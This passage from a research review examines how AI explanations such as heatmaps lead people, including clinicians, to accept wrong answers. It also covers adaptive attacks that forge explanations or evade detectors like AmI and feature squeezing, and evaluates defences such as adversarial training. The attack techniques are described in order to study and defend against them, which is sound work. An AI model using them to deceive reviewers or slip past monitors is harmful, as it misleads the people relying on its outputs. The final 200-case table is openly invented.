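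Other studies of clinicians reveal less about wrong answers. In one experiment described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, though the last increase was not statistically significant. These figures combine correct and incorrect predictions, so a heatmap that made the surgeons accept more of both could have left their overall accuracy almost unchanged.

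*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so any explanation that made participants agree with the advice more often would have improved their accuracy, even if it would also have made them accept more mistakes.

### Why a reason can make a wrong answer more acceptable

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people over-rely on explained answers. The effort of checking has the strongest support because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied it experimentally. Bansal and colleagues' participants also did little checking. In a sample of comments from people who saw explanations, only about 5% mentioned using them to validate the AI's reasoning, while 9% mentioned using them to read faster. For logic questions, which took more work to check, only 2% mentioned validating the reasoning.

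People may also mistake fluent writing for competence. Kim and colleagues found that participants rated justifications for wrong and right answers almost equally (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Participants did notice some faults in the content, since they rated contradictory explanations lower than consistent ones. But the study did not vary fluency separately, so it is only indirect evidence that fluency misleads people. Fluency also cannot explain why highlighted words increased overreliance on the AI in the beer-review task, since highlights have no prose style.

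People may also treat any explanation as a sign of a good system, without examining what it says. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it came without an explanation. But the written maze directions did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation, as they should have if this mechanism were general. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that hard-to-follow explanations did not act as an extra signal of trust. The heatmaps also did not lower clinicians' accuracy any further when the AI was biased. People may take ordinary prose as a sign of a good system, but not a list of directions or a coloured X-ray.

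An explanation may also confirm a guess a person has already made. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who saw no explanations or sources accepted wrong answers more often than right ones (78% against 67%), probably because the wrong answers seemed more plausible from the start. In the logic and review tasks, a quarter of the coded comments described deciding first and then checking the decision against the AI. Someone who works this way would have little cause to reconsider if the AI gave the same answer and a reason for it.

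Kim and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues could not test this, because they recorded participants' judgements only after showing them the AI's answer ($h_1$), not before ($h_0$). Their data therefore cannot distinguish people who changed their minds from people who were already wrong.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in how easily people could use the explanation to check the answer. The table compares wrong answers with and without an explanation. It omits Si and colleagues' experiment because no group in it saw the AI's verdict alone.

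| Experiment | What a reader had to do to catch the error | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | Know the facts, or notice a contradiction | More acceptance |
| Bansal and colleagues, logic questions | Find the flaw in an argument | Lower accuracy |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | Read past the highlighted words | Lower accuracy |
| Bansal and colleagues, book reviews | Read past the highlighted words | Higher accuracy |
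| Vasconcelos and colleagues, large mazes with written directions | Trace the directions step by step | No clear change |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, large mazes with a highlighted path | See that the path crosses a wall | Less acceptance |
| Jabbour and colleagues, chest X-rays | Infer a fault in the model from a heatmap | No clear change |

Ease of checking explains most of this pattern. It also fits Nguyen and colleagues' results on altered photographs, where training pictures helped people reject wrong labels for everyday objects but not for similar dog breeds. The two review tasks are the exception, because they used the same kind of highlights but gave opposite results.

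People seem more likely to notice an AI's mistake when the explanation contradicts the input or the answer than when it is merely irrelevant. For example, a path through a wall contradicts the maze, and two population figures can contradict a "yes" answer. A heatmap that highlights a bone doesn't contradict anything the clinician can see, so it gives her a reason to doubt the model only if she knows what it should highlight.

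The role of expertise is less clear, because none of these experiments gave the same task to experts and novices. The biased predictions misled the clinicians even though they knew much more about their task than Kim and colleagues' participants knew about theirs. But being able to diagnose pneumonia doesn't mean someone can read a heatmap. Explanations did no harm on book reviews, where most people could catch the AI's mistakes unaided.

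Higher stakes may encourage people to check, as the maze bonus did. A doctor treating a real patient has a stronger reason to be careful than one answering a survey, but she may also have less time to check.

### When an attacker chooses the mistake

An attacker can choose a photograph and a wrong class that people are likely to confuse, whereas ordinary mistakes can also occur on inputs that people find easy. Among these experiments, Kim and colleagues similarly chose questions that most people got wrong, and Si and colleagues used claims written to deceive. Their rates of overreliance are probably higher than everyday mistakes would produce, but closer to what an attacker could expect.

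An attacker can also discard weak explanations. When the three contradictory ones are excluded, Kim and colleagues' participants accepted 83% of explained wrong answers, compared with 73% of unexplained ones. That makes the effect of explanations about 10 points instead of 7, although the two percentages no longer cover the same questions. A model can also argue for a falsehood on request. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that models instructed to promote conspiracy theories substantially increased belief in them.

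The results are harder to apply to altered pictures, which, unlike factual questions, still contain evidence against the wrong answer. A maze contains even stronger evidence, because every path to a wrong exit crosses a wall, so an attacker could not give a true reason for choosing that exit. For the lesion, however, an attacker could truthfully say that "the middle is smooth and evenly brown", and the dermatologist could check that reason, find it correct and still accept the wrong diagnosis. Explanations that are easy to check therefore protect people only if checking them would reveal the error.

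Attacks may also be much rarer than the mistakes in these experiments. Theta was wrong half the time and the maze AI about a fifth of the time. If an attacker alters one photograph in a thousand, $p$ is 0.001 instead of 0.2, and $V$ has to be 200 times larger to justify the same effort. A missed melanoma may well be serious enough to justify it, but a dermatologist who has found hundreds of correct answers in a row may stop expecting an error. She also gets much slower feedback than the people who judged book reviews, who learned within seconds whether the AI had misled them.

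## Tests of defences

A defence can stop an attacker from changing the answer or make a false reason easier to notice. How much a test proves about a defence depends on what the attacker knew. An attack designed without knowledge of the defence may fail by accident. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts the perturbation to get past it.

### Training on attacked pictures

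In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging perturbation $\delta$, and the outer minimum is the developers' search for weights $\theta$ that withstand it. This standard form of adversarial training protects only the prediction. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues investigated whether developers also have to include the explanation in training in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (2026).

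They compared three prediction-only methods. PGD-AT trains on the altered pictures alone, TRADES balances accuracy on ordinary pictures against a steady prediction, and MART gives extra weight to pictures that the model finds difficult. The researchers then extended each method with a penalty for changes in the heatmap. For PGD-AT, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x), y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(h_\theta(\tilde x),\, h_{\theta'}(x)\big)$$

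The first term is the usual loss for the altered picture $\tilde x$. The second term measures how far the heatmap for $\tilde x$ is from the one the original model $\theta'$ gave for the unaltered picture. The study also covered three existing defences. RAR uses a similar penalty, while ATEX and CRC train models so that their explanations stay steady under small changes that are not attacks.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a small network, Grad-CAM heatmaps and a perturbation budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. In the attack shown in the table, the attacker wanted any wrong answer and a heatmap in the shape of a square. The attacker had white-box access and tuned the attack separately to each defended model. A heatmap counted as forged if it was close enough to the square, using a threshold based on seven people's judgements.

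| Training | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Heatmaps forged | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 0% | 99.8% | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 35.1% | 0.1% | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 31.5% | 0% | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.1% | 95 |
| PGD-AT with explanations | 77.8% | 26.0% | 0.5% | 607 |
| TRADES with explanations | 81.4% | 29.2% | 0% | 589 |
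| MART with explanations | 80.4% | 29.5% | 0% | 606 |
| RAR | 82.1% | 28.5% | 0% | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 3.7% | 22.2% | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 1.3% | 31.1% | 120 |

The prediction-only methods prevented almost all the forgeries and took about a sixth as long as their extended versions. They were also more accurate under attack, but the extended versions did slightly better on ordinary pictures. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how each method balances the two kinds of accuracy.

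All the defences protected the heatmap much better than the answer. The TRADES model classified about 80% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only about 32% under attack. When the attack succeeded, the heatmap usually stayed close to the one for the unaltered picture. The average squared difference was 0.02, compared with 0.17 for the undefended model. The attacker therefore gets a nearly unchanged explanation, which may be enough when the two classes look alike.

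A heatmap that fits the wrong class may be much closer to the original than a square is, and so easier for an attack to produce. Hahnemann and colleagues tested the extended methods on targets they were not trained on. Models trained against heatmaps covering the left half of the picture also resisted heatmaps covering the right half, with at most 1% forged. But these two targets were chosen to be as different as possible, and neither would explain why a model chose a particular class.

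In another experiment, they trained the extended PGD-AT on attacks that changed the heatmap but kept the answer, and an attacker with the same goal could still forge 99.9% of heatmaps. When they trained it on ordinary adversarial examples instead, the attacker forged only 0.2%. RAR showed the same pattern, though the extended TRADES resisted in both cases. Learning to resist wrong answers seems to steady the heatmap as well, which would fit the theorem that links the two for one-layer networks. Hahnemann and colleagues say the cause remains unclear, and they had trouble finding good training settings for attacks that keep the answer.

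Adversarial training is expensive for a clinic that is rarely attacked. TRADES lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 12.1 points and raised it under attack by 31.5 points. Overall accuracy improves only if the share of attacked pictures, $p$, satisfies

$$31.5\,p > 12.1\,(1-p)$$

This requires $p$ to exceed about 28%. A clinic might still accept the loss if attacks target its most serious cases. A larger network or a different dataset could change both figures.

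### An explainer that reacts to attacks

Zhang and colleagues proposed the opposite approach, which is to train the explainer so that its heatmap changes when someone attacks the picture. They call this adversarial interpretation distillation. It applies to explainers that are themselves trained networks. During training, the developers run ADV² on each picture $x$ to get an altered version $\mathcal{A}(x)$, and add the term

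$$\ell_{\mathrm{aid}}(x) = -\lVert g(x) - g(\mathcal{A}(x)) \rVert_1$$

Here $g$ is the explainer. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the two heatmaps become more different, whereas Hahnemann and colleagues' penalty rises.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on one explainer. They first added random noise that made the classifier mislabel 3% or 30% of the pictures, and the newly trained explainer produced much more distinct heatmaps than the ordinary one. When they then ran ADV² against the new one, the attack could no longer keep the heatmap close to the original. Heatmaps for unaltered pictures hardly changed.

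This result is promising against attacks that preserve the original explanation. It is less reassuring for explanation-consistent misclassification, because an attacker who wants the heatmap to support "benign" also wants it to change. The added term rewards any change in the heatmap, including a shift from the lesion's ragged border to its smooth middle, and the dermatologist sees only the new heatmap.

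### Smoothing

The curvature account suggests smoothing as a defence. Developers can replace ReLUs with softplus, or penalise large gradients or second derivatives during training. They can also smooth only a copy of the network and compute the heatmaps from that copy, which keeps the original model's accuracy but leaves its answers as easy to change as before.

The results for ATEX and CRC show that steadiness under mild changes is not enough. CRC compares a picture's explanations before and after random noise, and ATEX uses perturbations at right angles to the gradient. Neither trains against the worst perturbation an attacker could find. Both reduced forgeries of the square, but the attacker still caused wrong answers on more than 96% of pictures. CRC was designed for attacks that leave the answer unchanged, so a joint attack is a harder test than it was meant to pass.

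### Several explainers at once

Heatmaps forged for one explainer rarely carry over to another, so Zhang and colleagues suggest showing heatmaps from several explainers. When their attack tried to preserve a gradient heatmap, the average distance from the original was only 0.04. For the same altered pictures, the distance for CAM heatmaps was 0.24, about the same as after an ordinary attack that ignored explanations (0.22), so a second explainer might reveal the attack.

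Some forgeries partly transferred to explainers they were not designed for. Pictures altered to preserve the CAM heatmap gave a distance of 0.13 under a trained-network explainer, compared with 0.22 after an ordinary attack. An attacker who knows which explainers a system uses can also target them all at once, as the backdoor trained against three explainers did. Developers could choose explainers at random from the more than 150 that exist, but users would then have to learn to read many kinds of heatmap.

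Zhang and colleagues did not test an ensemble of explainers. They note that explainers often disagree on unaltered pictures too, so a clinic would need to know how much disagreement is normal before treating it as a warning. Agreement would not prove much either, since after an ordinary attack two heatmaps could mark different parts of the lesion and both appear to support "benign".

### Concepts that a machine can check

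Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, automated the comparison between a label and its reasons. They define a concept for each pair of classes, without giving it a name. The concept "dog/cat", for instance, stands for whatever dogs and cats share and the other classes lack. With ten classes there are 45 concepts, nine of which involve any one class. An extra layer on the classifier predicts which of the $M$ concepts are present, and a prediction $\hat y$ passes if

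$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat c_i = c_i^{\hat y}\big] \ge t$$

Here $\hat c_i$ records whether the layer detected concept $i$, and $c_i^{\hat y}$ records whether the predicted class should have it. On CIFAR-10 the researchers set $t$ to 1, so the answer "dog" passed only if the layer detected all nine dog concepts and none of the other 36.

The check helped identify ordinary mistakes. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 93% of the answers that passed were correct, compared with 48% of those that failed. It also caught 98% to 100% of the pictures altered by three standard attacks, but only 41% of those altered by a fourth, DeepFool. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it caught about half. None of these attacks was designed to evade the check.

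Nanda and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack that changed the label and the concepts together. To satisfy the check, it needed an average perturbation of 5.31 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.31 for changing the label alone. These figures are the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, with each pixel value as a coordinate. For pictures of clothing, the perturbation rose from 0.26 to 3.16.

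To test whether people notice such changes, the researchers recruited 25 online workers for each of several surveys. When workers judged single pictures, half of which were altered, they were right 49.8% of the time for the label-only attack, which is no better than guessing, and 85% for the adaptive one. When they saw the original and altered pictures side by side, they were right 58.8% and 95.7% of the time. The workers were looking for alterations and saw neither a label nor a reason, so the surveys do not measure whether they would have accepted a wrong answer.

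Attackers may also need smaller perturbations than the averages suggest. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and 59% of its CIFAR-10 pictures passed the check even though the attack was not designed to evade it. If those changes were as small as DeepFool's usually are, a small perturbation is often enough to change both the label and the explanation, and a better adaptive attack would find it.

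### Agreement between label and reason

Checking whether the label and the reason agree can catch an attacker who changes only the label. If she also has to make the reason match, the attack is harder, but when it succeeds the output passes the check. In Nanda and colleagues' system, the label and the concepts come from the same internal layers, so one perturbation can steer both.

Comparing the reason with the picture is a different check. The table applies both checks to the malignant lesion.

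| Output | Reason fits the label | Reason is true of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| "Benign, because the border is ragged" | No | Yes |
| "Benign, because the border is smooth" | Yes | No |
| "Benign, because the middle is smooth and evenly brown" | Yes | Yes |

The second output passes the agreement check, but anyone who looks at the border can see that the reason is false. A program could make the same comparison, as Gulshad and colleagues' object detector did. It should not share the classifier's image encoder, because the perturbation may have corrupted that encoder's output.

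The third output passes both checks because its reason is true but incomplete. The checks could catch it only if the system had to report on every property that matters for the diagnosis, including the border. A fixed checklist of these properties would make it harder for an attacker to select only the true facts that support the wrong diagnosis.

### The AmI detector

AmI, a detector for face recognition systems, illustrates the importance of adaptive testing. Its name comes from the paper that introduced it, *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018). According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), the method assumes that correct predictions rest on features people understand, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. It works in three steps:

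1. It finds the neurons associated with those features, called witness neurons.
2. It makes a copy of the network in which the witness neurons have more influence and the others less.
3. It gives the picture to both networks and rejects it if they name different people.

The following year, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) answered its title question with a one-word abstract, "No". Carlini reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% for attacks that aimed at any wrong identity. Some attacks that were not adapted to AmI worked just as well. The conference had given the original paper a distinction reserved for about 3% of submissions, so expert review had not revealed the weakness.

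*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) reopened the dispute by reporting that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and still works against Carlini's attack under different settings. It also criticises Carlini for counting only the attacks that AmI missed. This criticism is fair because a detector can also fail by rejecting genuine photographs, and a setting that makes the two networks disagree more often may increase both detections and false alarms. But stopping an existing attack with new settings does not show that AmI would stop an attacker who knew those settings and adjusted to them.

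AmI also has a weakness specific to joint attacks. If an attacker alters a face so that the eyes and nose support the wrong identity, strengthening the witness neurons strengthens the wrong answer. The two networks then agree, so AmI does not detect the attack.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they tested another detector, feature squeezing, which compares the model's predictions for a picture and for a simplified copy, such as a blurred one. At first, blurring exposed more than 97% of ADV² inputs. The researchers then added a term to the attack that made the two predictions agree, and the detection rate fell considerably. The attacker lost almost no control over the heatmap, whose overlap with the original went from 0.65 to 0.61 for one explainer and from 0.93 to 0.94 for another.

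Adversarial training has the most convincing results of the defences tested since AmI, because Hahnemann and colleagues tuned the attack to each defended model. The results are still only upper limits on its protection, since a stronger attack could lower them.

### Helping people notice

Some interventions that researchers tested on ordinary mistakes could also help against attacks. In Kim and colleagues' study, links to sources lowered acceptance of explained wrong answers by about six points. Si and colleagues found that showing people arguments for both sides helped them when the AI was wrong but reduced their accuracy when it was right. A general warning may do little, judging by Lakkaraju and Bastani's study of law students.

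A second opinion could help more if the second reader sees the photograph but not the AI's output. A perturbation that people cannot see should not affect her diagnosis, and she would not see the forged reason. Suppose a dermatologist accepts 40% of false "benign" results, and a colleague who works without the AI misreads 15% of the same lesions. If their errors are independent, they would both miss 6% of these lesions. The true figure would probably be higher, because lesions that look benign mislead both readers and an attacker would prefer to use such lesions.

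When attacks are rare, most of a detector's warnings can come from unaltered pictures. Nanda and colleagues' check caught 99% of ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 9% of unaltered pictures. If a system with those rates received 100,000 pictures, 100 of them attacked, it would catch 99 attacks and flag about 8,990 unaltered pictures, so only about one warning in 92 would point to an attack. Some of the other warnings would still be useful, because about half of the flagged unaltered pictures had wrong labels anyway. A clinic could reasonably present such a warning as a sign of an unreliable answer, but not as evidence of tampering.

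### An evaluation with 200 invented cases

The following example shows how a clinic could test defences against the whole attack. It uses 200 photographs of malignant lesions, all of which the classifier labels correctly at first. An attacker who knows the defence then tries to get "benign" with a matching reason. The evaluation scores each case in three ways:

- A program records whether the label is wrong.
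- Judges who see the photograph and the reason, but not the label, say which class the reason supports.
- Dermatologists who do not know about the attack accept or reject the label after seeing the complete output.

The clinic compares a defence that makes the answer harder to change with one that makes the reason harder to forge. All the numbers are invented.

| Cases out of 200 | No defence | Defence of the answer | Defence of the reason |
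|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 160 | 70 | 160 |
| Wrong label with a matching reason | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Accepted with a matching reason | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong label with any other reason | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Accepted with any other reason | 12 | 3 | 30 |
| All accepted wrong labels | 72 | 33 | 60 |

Dermatologists still accept 60 wrong labels with the defence of the reason, but only 33 with the defence of the answer. A combined success rate would not show this difference, because it would count only cases with a wrong label, a matching reason and a dermatologist who accepted the result. That rate falls from 30% without a defence to 15% with either one, and it leaves out every case in which a dermatologist accepted a wrong label despite a poor reason.

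The combined rate also does not show how much the matching reasons contributed. If a comparable group of dermatologists saw the same wrong labels without reasons and accepted 40% of them, they would accept 64 of the 160 wrong labels from the test without a defence. The attacker's explanations would then have added only eight acceptances, although 60 cases met all three conditions. With the defence of the reason, dermatologists accepted 60 labels instead of 64, so the explanations would have slightly helped them reject wrong labels.

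A classifier that called every lesion malignant would get a perfect result even on the separate scores. The clinic therefore also has to test each defence on unaltered photographs of benign and malignant lesions, and count how many correct answers the defence loses and how many of the remaining correct answers the dermatologists reject.
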